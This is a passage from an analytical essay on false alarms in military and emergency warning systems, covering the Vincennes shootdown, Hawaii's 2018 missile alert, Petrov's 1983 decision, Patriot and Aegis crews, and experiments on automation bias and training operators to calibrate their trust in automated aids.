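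### Did the crew see what it expected?

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the testimony differed so much from the tapes. Drawing on their advice, he concluded that the operator who reported the descent had probably distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The report calls this *scenario fulfillment*, in which an operator who is sure he is watching an attack perceives the details an attack should have.

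The specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed, so their explanation is an after-the-fact opinion. The mistake's persistence gives their explanation some support. More than nine hours after the shootdown, Vincennes was still reporting an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. The aircraft had passed through that altitude only as it fell, about half a minute after the missiles hit it. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

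*Machine Failing*, an article on software and military accidents, emphasizes the equipment more. Aegis did not display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to mentally compare altitudes from different moments. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on the system in the 1970s, had argued unsuccessfully for displaying the rate of altitude change. Fogarty himself thought someone might have mistaken falling range figures for altitude.

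The article also describes a possible mix-up over track numbers, which Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway reconstructed. Vincennes had first numbered the airliner 4474, but Aegis switched to 4131, the number that Sides was using. Another ship's data then assigned 4474 to an American naval aircraft over the Gulf of Oman that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked for 4474 would have received the altitude of an aircraft that was descending. Fogarty's log records that about two minutes before the shootdown, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and found an aircraft 110 miles away at 448 knots, very close to the 445 knots that the crew reported. But this operator was not the man who kept reporting the descent. Fogarty concluded that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not settle whether somebody looked up 4474.

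These explanations can all be partly right. A poor display makes slips easy, and expectation affects which slips people notice. A report that the F-14 was diving at the ship fitted what most of the team already believed, whereas a report that it was behaving like an airliner would have made someone check it.

Expectation can be reasonable, since attacks are more likely during a battle than on a quiet day. It should affect how much evidence the crew demands, but not how they read their instruments. If an operator reports a descent because he already believes the aircraft is an F-14, and the captain treats that report as further evidence that it is one, they have counted the same belief twice.

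Suppose a captain starts with a 5% chance that a contact is attacking and hears three reports, each three times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner. If the reports are independent, they raise the chance to about 59%. If all three follow from one wrong identification, they count as no more than one, and the chance is about 14%. The 5% is a guess. The traffic suggests a lower figure, since more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf, and over 20,000 had done so since the Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on shipping in February. But few of those flights had headed straight for a ship during a gun battle.

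### Stress and short deadlines narrow the search

Laboratory studies help explain why nobody checked the altitude properly. Keinan (1987), in *Decision Making Under Stress*, gave 101 students decision problems on a computer. Even with no time limit, the stress of threatened electric shocks made students more likely to answer before they had looked at all the options, and they looked through the options less systematically.

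Time pressure alone can change how people use information. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988) had people choose between gambles on a screen that hid each payoff and probability until they opened it. With 25 seconds to choose, people mainly worked faster. With 15 seconds, they were also more selective about the information they looked at and changed how they compared the gambles.

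Such narrowing can be sensible. Someone with time for one check does better to make the most informative one than to rush through five. On Vincennes, altitude was a good choice for that check, because a fighter attacking with bombs or missiles would probably not keep climbing. The experiments used students and mild threats, so they cannot show how much a gun battle narrows attention. Because they measured how widely people search, they explain a skipped check better than they explain why the crew's errors made an attack seem more likely. General George Crist, the regional commander, recommended that the Navy study the effects of stress in battle simulations, and a training programme followed.

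### A drill that sounded real

On 13 January 2018, during an exercise, a warning officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent phones, televisions and radios across the state an alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. The alert ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." Tension between the United States and North Korea was high at the time.

The exercise message before Hawaii's false alert included both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill". Federal Communications Commission (FCC) staff reported that the officer missed the first phrase and heard the second, according to *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*, a summary by the public-safety communications council NPSTC. His colleagues understood that it was a drill. Asking one of them could have exposed the mistake, but an officer who feels certain has no reason to ask.

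The employee who sent Hawaii's false missile alert said he believed the attack was real, and the evidence for this is largely his own word. The FCC's preliminary findings left open whether he had mistaken the drill for an attack or had known it was a drill and sent the alert by accident, according to Next TV's *FCC: Human Error, Lack of Safeguards Led to Hawaii's False Alarm*. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* reports that the FCC eventually accepted his account and identified the main human error as a failure to hear or understand the instructions showing that the exercise was a test. Inside Towers' *FCC Considers Next Steps After False Hawaii WEA, EAS Alert* reports that the state's inquiry found he had confused drills with real events before, and the agency dismissed him. That history points to a personal weakness, but the agency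 had still let him alert the whole state based on his own interpretation of a phone message.

Hawaii's false missile alert went out at 8:07 a.m. By 8:10 officials had received it on their own phones and begun to cancel it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018). But the public waited 13 minutes for an authoritative denial on social media and 38 minutes for a correction through the alert system itself, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018). The state had prepared for a real missile but had no plan for correcting a false alarm.

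KPBS (2018) reported that the FCC afterwards advised emergency workers to stop using "This is not a drill" in exercises. Such realistic wording may help trainees take a drill seriously, but it also means that the one phrase that should distinguish a real attack from a drill no longer does.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite-warning centre south of Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. In less than five minutes he decided the alarm was false and told his superiors so. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the satellite's error. He explained his reasons in *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (The Washington Post, 1999).

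Stanislav Petrov's best-known reason for judging the 1983 alarm false was that it showed only five missiles. His superiors had told him many times that a nuclear attack would be massive, and he thought nobody would start a war with five. He also knew that the satellite system was "raw" because the Soviet Union had rushed it into service, and ground radars showed nothing.

The lack of radar detections gave Petrov little information at that moment, because the radars could not detect anything beyond the horizon and would have shown nothing yet even in a real attack. It became informative only later. Petrov told BBC News that he could not relax until the missiles should have landed, about 23 minutes after the alarm.

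The low missile count was evidence that the alarm was false. In the crisis version of the earlier worked example, an alarm from satellites alone is real about one time in 200. Suppose that one attack in 50 would begin with five missiles or fewer, while reflected sunlight nearly always looks like only a few missiles. The count then lowers the chance of a real attack to about one in 10,000. But an officer using those figures would have judged the alarm probably false even without the count. Petrov seems to have reasoned this way too. He told the Sun Journal that relations with the United States could not have been worse, but that one would have to be "completely crazy" to launch such an attack.

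The rule treats small attacks as unlikely, so an officer who follows it and dismisses every apparent attack of five missiles or fewer will miss any real one. An enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how a small attack might make military sense. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. Its path crossed the route that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A single missile there could have set off nuclear explosions at high altitude to blind the radars before a larger attack. Russian commanders apparently took the single rocket very seriously. Forden, Podvig and Postol think satellites helped to reassure them by showing no launches from the American missile fields.

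Petrov had learned to expect a massive attack, and that expectation could also have caused an overreaction. The November 1979 alert in Cheyenne Mountain simulated just such an attack. An officer who relied on the number of missiles would have believed the display, but the American crews rejected it because the sensors had detected nothing. Knowing that a satellite system is unreliable is a safer reason for doubt than a belief about how an enemy would start a war, because the enemy can attack differently.

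Petrov's judgement was one of several safeguards. The alert had already reached the General Staff automatically, headquarters between him and the General Staff were also assessing it, and Soviet plans called for retaliation after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Still, he gave the right advice when agreeing with the computer would have been easier.

### When a low threshold is rational

Fear of a catastrophic miss lowers the response threshold. Under the decision rule from the worked example, if correct decisions carry no penalty and a miss is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, a crew should act when the probability of attack exceeds 1 / (1 + *r*). That threshold is 50% if both errors are equally bad, 10% if a miss is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

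Crowe's defence of Rogers depends on such a threshold. In endorsing Fogarty's report, he argued that the false F-14 identification was not critical, because the crew would have treated any possibly hostile aircraft on that course the same way. He noted that an attacker might hide in an air corridor or use a civil transponder code, and wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise". But if an attacker could imitate each sign of an airliner, almost nothing the crew could observe in four minutes would have proved that the aircraft was one.

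In the example of the three reports, a captain with a threshold of 50% would fire at 59% but not at 14%, so counting the same belief twice would change his decision. With a threshold of 10% he would fire either way, as Crowe suggested. That threshold implies that losing the ship would be nine times as bad as destroying the aircraft. If each life counts equally and the aircraft carries 290 people, the ship would have to carry more than 2,600 to justify this threshold. Rogers did not know how many people were on board, and an unidentified aircraft might have carried only its crew. Captains also have a special duty to protect their own sailors. The calculation still shows how much risk a low threshold can impose on people who have no part in the fight.

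A low threshold for acting is rational when a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm, acting would prevent that harm, and waiting would not produce useful evidence in time. It is never a reason to skip a check that the crew has time to make. The aircraft was closing at five to six miles a minute, so it would have come about half a mile closer during a five-second look at the altitude readout.

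Personal consequences can lead an officer to act on weaker evidence than the consequences for everyone else would justify. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Crowe and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, said the crew had been unwilling to take chances with the ship's safety, and that the Navy planned no discipline. Petrov was right, yet investigators pressed him hard about why he had not written everything down that night. He told BBC News that nobody would have said a word against him if he had reported an attack. Both officers had reason to think they would face worse consequences for missing an attack than for a false alarm.

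### Are quick protective steps an overreaction?

Officers who favour quick action can reasonably argue that some early steps are not overreactions. Starting a bomber's engines or sending people to shelter does not require believing that an attack is under way. These steps are reversible and preserve the ability to respond while the crew finds out. They also lose their value if the crew waits for confirmation, which is why SAC started its bombers' engines in June 1980 on doubtful data. An evaluator who marked every such step as an overreaction would teach crews to hesitate when delay is most dangerous.

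Protective steps have drawbacks, however. Crews and the public may respond less each time a step is repeated, as Ukrainians did to air-raid alerts. A step may also be harder to reverse than it looks. In principle, people in Hawaii could have left their shelters at 8:10, but the agency had no quick way to tell them.

Even a cautious step such as issuing a warning can create misleading evidence. Vincennes broadcast nine warnings before firing, five on a military emergency frequency and four on an international one. Some addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot might not have realised they were meant for him. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic controllers. Rogers counted the silence among his reasons to fire, although an airliner that could not hear the warnings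 would also have been silent.

An opponent may also mistake the precaution for preparation to attack. The Washington Post recounts that in 1983 the Soviet leadership was looking for signs of a surprise attack, and that weeks after Petrov's alarm NATO held an exercise, Able Archer, that simulated raising the alert levels of American nuclear forces in Europe. If one side's precautions make the other side think an attack is more likely, the other side's crews become more likely to believe a false alarm.

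## How operators come to trust computers too much or too little

Besides an expectation about the enemy, the officers on duty have an opinion of the computer that shows them an alarm, and they can trust that computer too much or too little. The usual terms come from *Humans and Automation* (1997), by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Misuse means relying on a machine more than it deserves, and disuse means neglecting a machine that would help. They called it abuse when managers and designers automate a task without thinking about the people left to supervise it.

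Later writers call it automation bias when someone goes along with a computer's output, or with the absence of an alarm, despite available evidence to the contrary. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a computer's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. Either can lead to complacency or overreaction, depending on what the computer shows.

| | The computer wrongly shows an attack | The computer rightly shows an attack | The computer wrongly shows nothing | The computer rightly shows nothing |
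|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew trusts it too much | Overreaction | No harm | Miss | No harm |
| Crew trusts it too little | No harm | Miss | No harm | Overreaction to some weaker sign |

Telling crews to be more sceptical of computers would reduce the errors that come from too much trust and increase those that come from too little. Crews need calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the computer is in the case at hand.

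### How trust grows and breaks

Bonnie Muir proposed in 1987 that people come to trust a machine much as they come to trust another person, by seeing whether it behaves predictably. She and Neville Moray later tested this with a simulated milk-pasteurising plant, in which volunteers could run a pump by hand or leave it on automatic. The experiments, published in 1996, showed that trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed. The more people trusted it, the more they left it on automatic and the less they watched it. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even an error that did not affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same pump, but not to separate equipment.

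John Lee and Moray used a similar plant to follow trust over time, and reported in *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992) that trust dropped when a fault occurred and recovered only gradually. Two years later they also considered people's confidence in their own ability. Operators tended to choose automatic control when they trusted the machine more than themselves, and manual control when they trusted themselves more. An officer can therefore ignore a good computer because he overrates his own judgement, or follow a poor computer because he underrates his own judgement.

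A simple model with invented numbers shows why slow recovery of trust matters to a warning crew. In the model, trust runs from 0 to 1, each success closes 5% of the gap to full trust, and each visible failure cuts trust by a third. One failure lowers an officer's trust from 0.9 to 0.6, and he then needs about 27 successes in a row to return to 0.9. If his crew handles one possible threat every 23 days, as in the earlier estimate for 1979, that takes about 20 months.

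Losing trust quickly can be sensible, since a failure may mean something is still broken. The chip that failed on 3 June 1980 failed again three days later. But people also abandon aids that still outperform them. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including some mistaken ones, were less willing to use it than people who had not seen it perform. This was true even of those who had seen the model outperform a human forecaster.

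Lee and Katrina See reviewed this research in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They wanted trust to be specific as well as calibrated, so that operators judge a particular component at a particular time instead of "the computer" as a whole. On 6 June 1980, a SAC officer with specific trust would have doubted the missile counts from NORAD while engineers looked for the fault, but still believed the display fed directly by the satellites.

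### Why people stop checking a steady aid

A computer that works well for a long time causes a different problem, which Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers in a simple flight simulation had to steer, manage fuel and watch gauges for engine faults. An automatic system dealt with most of the faults, and the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed. For some people the system always caught the same share, either 14 or 9 of every 16 faults. For others it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

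People whose system had constant reliability noticed about a third of the faults it missed, while people whose system alternated in reliability noticed about four-fifths. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. There was no difference in a second experiment, where the volunteers had only the gauges to watch. In the first experiment, those with the constant system seem to have shifted their attention from the automated task to the ones they had to do by hand.

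*Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2016), a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, found the same pattern in later research. People made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) infer that greater accuracy itself makes automation bias more likely. The comparison does not quite establish that, because the aids differed in how steady their accuracy was as well as how high. In the 1993 experiment, the constant and alternating systems both caught about 72% of faults on average, so steadiness must have made the difference there. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo provided more direct evidence in 2007, when they found that people monitored a system less well as it became more reliable.

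A highly reliable aid can still leave fewer faults uncaught than an unreliable one, even if its user has largely stopped looking. Suppose people notice a third of the faults missed by an aid with steady reliability, and four-fifths of those missed by an aid whose reliability alternates. If the alternating aid misses 28% of faults, about 6% of all faults go uncaught. A steady aid that misses 12.5% does worse, leaving about 8% uncaught, but one that misses fewer than about 8% does better. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 20 studies in 2007 and estimated that a diagnostic aid must be about 70% reliable to be useful. Below that, people did worse with an aid than without one.

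What the aid does also matters. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. People coped worst when the automation chose the action as well as analysing information.

A warning crew's computers are more like the constant system than the alternating one. NORAD's staff guessed that there were two or three transmission errors a year, so with five crews sharing the duty, an officer might see one every two years. Unlike the volunteers who showed the 1993 effect, the officer seldom has a second task when a possible threat appears. This helps, because the effect disappeared when volunteers had only one task.

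### The Army's Patriot crews

There is no public record of how trust in computers changed among American missile-warning crews, but the Army's Patriot air-defence system is better documented. Its radar finds aircraft and missiles, its computer classifies them, and its launchers shoot them down. A person must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

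*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a history by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. Hawley reports that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Few objects at that altitude could be mistaken for a warhead, and commanders would have tolerated many mistakes in a nuclear war. Patriot worked in lower and more crowded airspace, where the computer's rules handled ambiguous cases badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use automatic mode.

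The 1991 Gulf War changed that. Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because Iraqi Scud missiles came too fast for a person to take part in each step. Hawley writes that the Army left the war "very full of itself" about Patriot, and that complacency and unwarranted trust followed. There had been reasons for caution. Soldiers told of near-shootdowns of friendly aircraft, but since nothing was hit, these apparently did little to reduce trust. In the last days of the war, Patriot also failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. According to *Machine Failing*, Army investigators traced that failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Engineers already had a correction, but nobody had made it a priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

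In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the direction the Army was taking. He says the Army then reduced both its crews' experience and their training. It focused training on certifying people for the crew rotation and measured success by how well they carried out fixed drills. Staff moved on before they became expert. Hawley argues that "an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew" is in practice fully automated, because the person at the console has no basis for overruling it.

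During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March it classified a British Tornado as a missile homing on its radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado. A Patriot radar later locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. About a week after the Tornado was lost, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley counts two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. *Machine Failing* gives a rate of 25% (three in 12) because it includes the F-16, at which Patriot did not fire. If the other nine engagements in Hawley's count were against real missiles, a crew that accepted every classification would have been right about 82% of the time and would have shot down a friendly aircraft the other 18%.

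Before the second shootdown, commanders had tried to restore human judgement by telling units to keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired. But they left the engagement mode on automatic. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the displays, the officer directing the battalion ordered launchers brought to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to be prepared. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires by itself. An interceptor was launched at the false missile and hit the F/A-18. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered that unfair and thought hindsight had made the error look more obvious than it was.

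This case is disturbing for anyone designing precautions. Whether raising the launcher's readiness could be reversed depended on a setting elsewhere in the system, although the step looks like starting a bomber's engines, which gains time and can be undone. The safeguard worked only for someone who had that setting in mind.

### Was it the crews or the machine?

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the shootdowns in 2005. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the board's findings to argue that the Army had built automation bias into its organisation. Guidance from 2002 made automatic the normal engagement mode. Training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and crews learned to react quickly and trust the system "without question". In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator who could have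 vetoed the shot approved it against a wrongly identified target.

*Machine Failing* puts more weight on the manufacturer and the way the Army buys software. Patriot's equipment for telling friend from foe performed poorly. The problem had already come up in exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Developers brought in users only at the end, when they could no longer afford to change the basic design. Hawley's work also supports this view. His laboratory began its own inquiry as a study of operators' vigilance, but ended by warning against blaming the operators too much.

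These explanations are compatible, since Patriot often misidentified aircraft and the crews' training made them unlikely to check its identifications. But the explanations don't settle how much the crews trusted Patriot. *Machine Failing* reports that most of Patriot's identification problems were well known to operators, and that pilots were afraid to fly near it. People who follow a machine they know makes mistakes may not trust it at all. They may simply have no approved procedure for doing anything else, which was Podvig's complaint about the officers of June 1980. If so, teaching crews about the machine's limits would have changed little without a rule for handling doubtful tracks.

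Hawley's testimony should be treated with some caution, because he had warned the Army in writing and his account supports his own warning. But the Army's own board also criticised the rote drills, so the claim about training does not rest on him alone. Nobody can say whether better-trained crews would have saved the Tornado in the one minute they had.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so a crew could now miss a real one while waiting for approval. Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war, and that, luckily, no more missiles came. In under two weeks, Patriot had gone from being trusted too much to being barely used. Hawley also warns that operators who trust the system too little and supervise it too closely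 could be overwhelmed during a mass missile attack.

### The Navy's Aegis crews

The Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships. It too can identify tracks by preset rules, pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire unless somebody intervenes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita chose the two systems because their technology is very similar but the two services govern it very differently.

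| | Army Patriot, 2003 | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement as the default | People decide, even when automatic functions are on |
| Who identifies a track | Largely the computer | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand |
| What training stressed | Fixed drills and quick reaction | The operator's responsibility and the equipment's fallibility |
| Best-known failure | Crews accepted wrong classifications | A crew misread correct data |

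The last column covers the shootdown of the Iranian airliner by USS Vincennes, and sources differ on what kind of failure it was. Both papers led by Lauren Kahn say Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the 2026 paper treats the crew's error as a case of algorithm aversion. *Machine Failing* claims only that Aegis supplied accurate data. That fits the official inquiry better, since the crew had labelled the track themselves and then misreported its altitude. The distinction matters because a crew that rejects a system's correct identification needs a different remedy from one that misreads its data.

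Crews can prefer human judgement to the computer's and still be quick to fire. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues (2024) warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty and tells crews to send aircraft to look at the contact. If there is no time for that and no correct reply, the manual tells them, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Sailors following this rule would doubt the machine and fire anyway, because the Navy had reduced its reliance on the computer without requiring stronger evidence before firing.

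The comparison has weaknesses beyond the small number of accidents. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so its sceptical guidance may reflect lessons from the shootdown rather than the doctrine the crew had learned. Ships and land batteries also face different traffic. Without a count of all the tracks each service's crews identified, nobody can say which approach produced a lower error rate.

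### Nine thousand people judge an aircraft

Unlike accidents, experiments can provide counts of how often people trust computers too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn reported one of the largest in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which *International Studies Quarterly* published in 2024. In 2022 they surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented city dwellers.

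Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's by comparing the shape of its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did ten real ones. They had 10 seconds for each of the first five and 7 seconds for each of the rest, when part of the aircraft was fully hidden. After each answer, most received a recommendation and could change their answer. The adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm that either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

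Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. They measured AI background with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The table shows the estimated chance that a person changed an answer after advice from an algorithm.

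| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve rises and then falls, as predicted, but the differences are modest and the right-hand end is based on few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

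Other influences were similar in size. Harder rounds raised the chance of changing an answer after algorithmic advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the algorithm as thoroughly tested raised it by 1.7 points. Each practice round a person had answered correctly lowered the chance by about 1.1 points. People who got all five right changed their answers after an algorithm's advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Lee and Moray similarly found in their pasteurising plant that people who are sure of themselves take less advice.

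However, changing one's answer is the right choice when the advice is right. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, so both the "extensively tested" adviser and the unfinished one were correct about half the time, which is no better than guessing on a question with two possible answers. Participants could not have known this, since they received feedback only in the practice rounds. The curve therefore shows how willing people are to take an algorithm's advice, and is weaker evidence of whether their trust was calibrated. Horowitz and Kahn do report one result on accuracy: among people who had done badly in practice, the share of consequential changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

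### The same task at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the public could stand in for the military on this task because there was no reason to expect the two to differ. In May 2025, they and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same exercise to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn and colleagues (2026) compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

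| | Public (702) | Cadets (236) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| AI background index, 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Changed answer after any advice | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong advice from an algorithm, as a share of easier rounds with algorithmic advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Estimated chance of following an algorithm's advice when it was wrong | 18.2% (range 15.0–21.3) | 8.3% (range 4.4–12.1) |
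| Counted as rejecting right advice from an algorithm | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The estimates of 18.2% and 8.3% come from a model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and AI background. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals and do not overlap. In the model, a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower than a comparable member of the public's. The analysis covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

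Cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public's rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. These rates are about half those in the paper's summary tables, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the cadets changed their answers less often than the public in both sets of figures. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to the testing description as better-calibrated trust. The cadets did respond sensibly to what they were told, but the description did not indicate how often the adviser was right. An officer who relies on a contractor's account of its testing could be misled in the same way.

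When asked about AI in general, more cadets than members of the public saw beneficial uses for it, and more also thought it dangerous. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

The paper also predicted that cadets would reject good advice less often, and concluded from the last row of the table that they did not. That row probably cannot support any conclusion. The paper says the analysis covers rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but the counts of 1,592 and 516 are close to the total number of easier rounds with algorithmic advice in each group, which are about 1,580 and 519 when calculated from the published shares.

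The 229 rejections of good advice seem to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet's correct first answer and the cadet kept it. About 258 of the cadets' rounds would have contained right advice. If their first answers were as good as in practice, they were already correct in about 199 of those rounds, which leaves at most 59 in which a cadet could have rejected good advice. It is still unclear whether cadets are less prone to algorithm aversion.

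The lower rate of following wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI, but say they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, so the comparison between cadets and the public was not randomized. The cadets were also much better at the task from the start, and people who can recognise the aircraft need less advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but each score comes from only five rounds. After accounting for whether participants were cadets or members of the public, the model also showed no significant effect of AI background, which counts against the idea that knowing about AI made the difference.

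Other differences between the groups could matter too. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, while the cadets all attended one American academy and answered in 2025. According to the study, the gap in time is unimportant because the task depends on recognising shapes. The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited by the course director, and earned a tiny amount of course credit. None had served on a warning crew, and a wrong answer about a drawing of an aircraft harmed nobody. Hawley's account suggests that, after training, an organisation's default settings and crew rotations can undo good habits that a young officer brings to the job.

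Both experiments also tested only one half of automation bias, the acceptance of wrong advice. Participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice, so the results don't cover people who fail to act because a computer gave no alert. A warning crew would make that error if it failed to act on a single doubtful track reported by a radar site operator because the headquarters display showed no alert.

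## Training methods tested against complacency and overreaction

The West Point comparison could not show that training made the cadets more careful, because people do not become cadets at random. Experiments that randomly assign training give better evidence. The public ones tested students and some military officers, but no missile-warning crews, and most counted only misses or only false alarms. A method that reduces misses may do so only by lowering the threshold for responding, so its effect on false alarms matters just as much.

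### Practice with an aid that fails

In failure-exposure training, an automated aid goes wrong during practice so that trainees learn to check it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tried this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, the aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

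The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout practice for half of them. For the others, it gave no alarm for two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenters told them afterwards what they had overlooked. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

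| | Warned only | Warned and exposed to missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute before a fault | 14 | 19 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

A spoken warning did very little, since four-fifths of the students who had only been warned overlooked the first fault the system missed. After that, they did about as well as the others. In many jobs the training would be unnecessary because people would soon learn from the first failure, but a warning crew can't rely on learning that way if its first failure happens during a real attack.

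The exposure helped students only with the kind of failure they had met, and did not make them better at catching a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory in which, conversely, trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not search more for faults when the aid showed none. A warning crew would therefore need to practise both with a headquarters display that shows nothing during a real launch and with one that shows missiles when there are none.

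People who have seen an aid give a wrong diagnosis seem less likely to follow the next wrong one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), gave a similar task to 88 students who had first passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. The aid gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Half the students had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. Two of those 44 followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. Whether the aid had been right five times or twenty made no significant difference.

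Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. An instructor who marks only whether a crew made the check would have passed them. Asking the officer to say what the second display shows, and whether it agrees with the first, would be a better test.

These experiments give little idea of how large the benefit would be elsewhere, because the groups were small and between 20% and 75% of participants in this laboratory's earlier studies followed a wrong diagnosis. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the wider research, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The results above are compatible with that, since exposure reduced errors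 without eliminating them and ordinary practice with a reliable aid left students unprepared.

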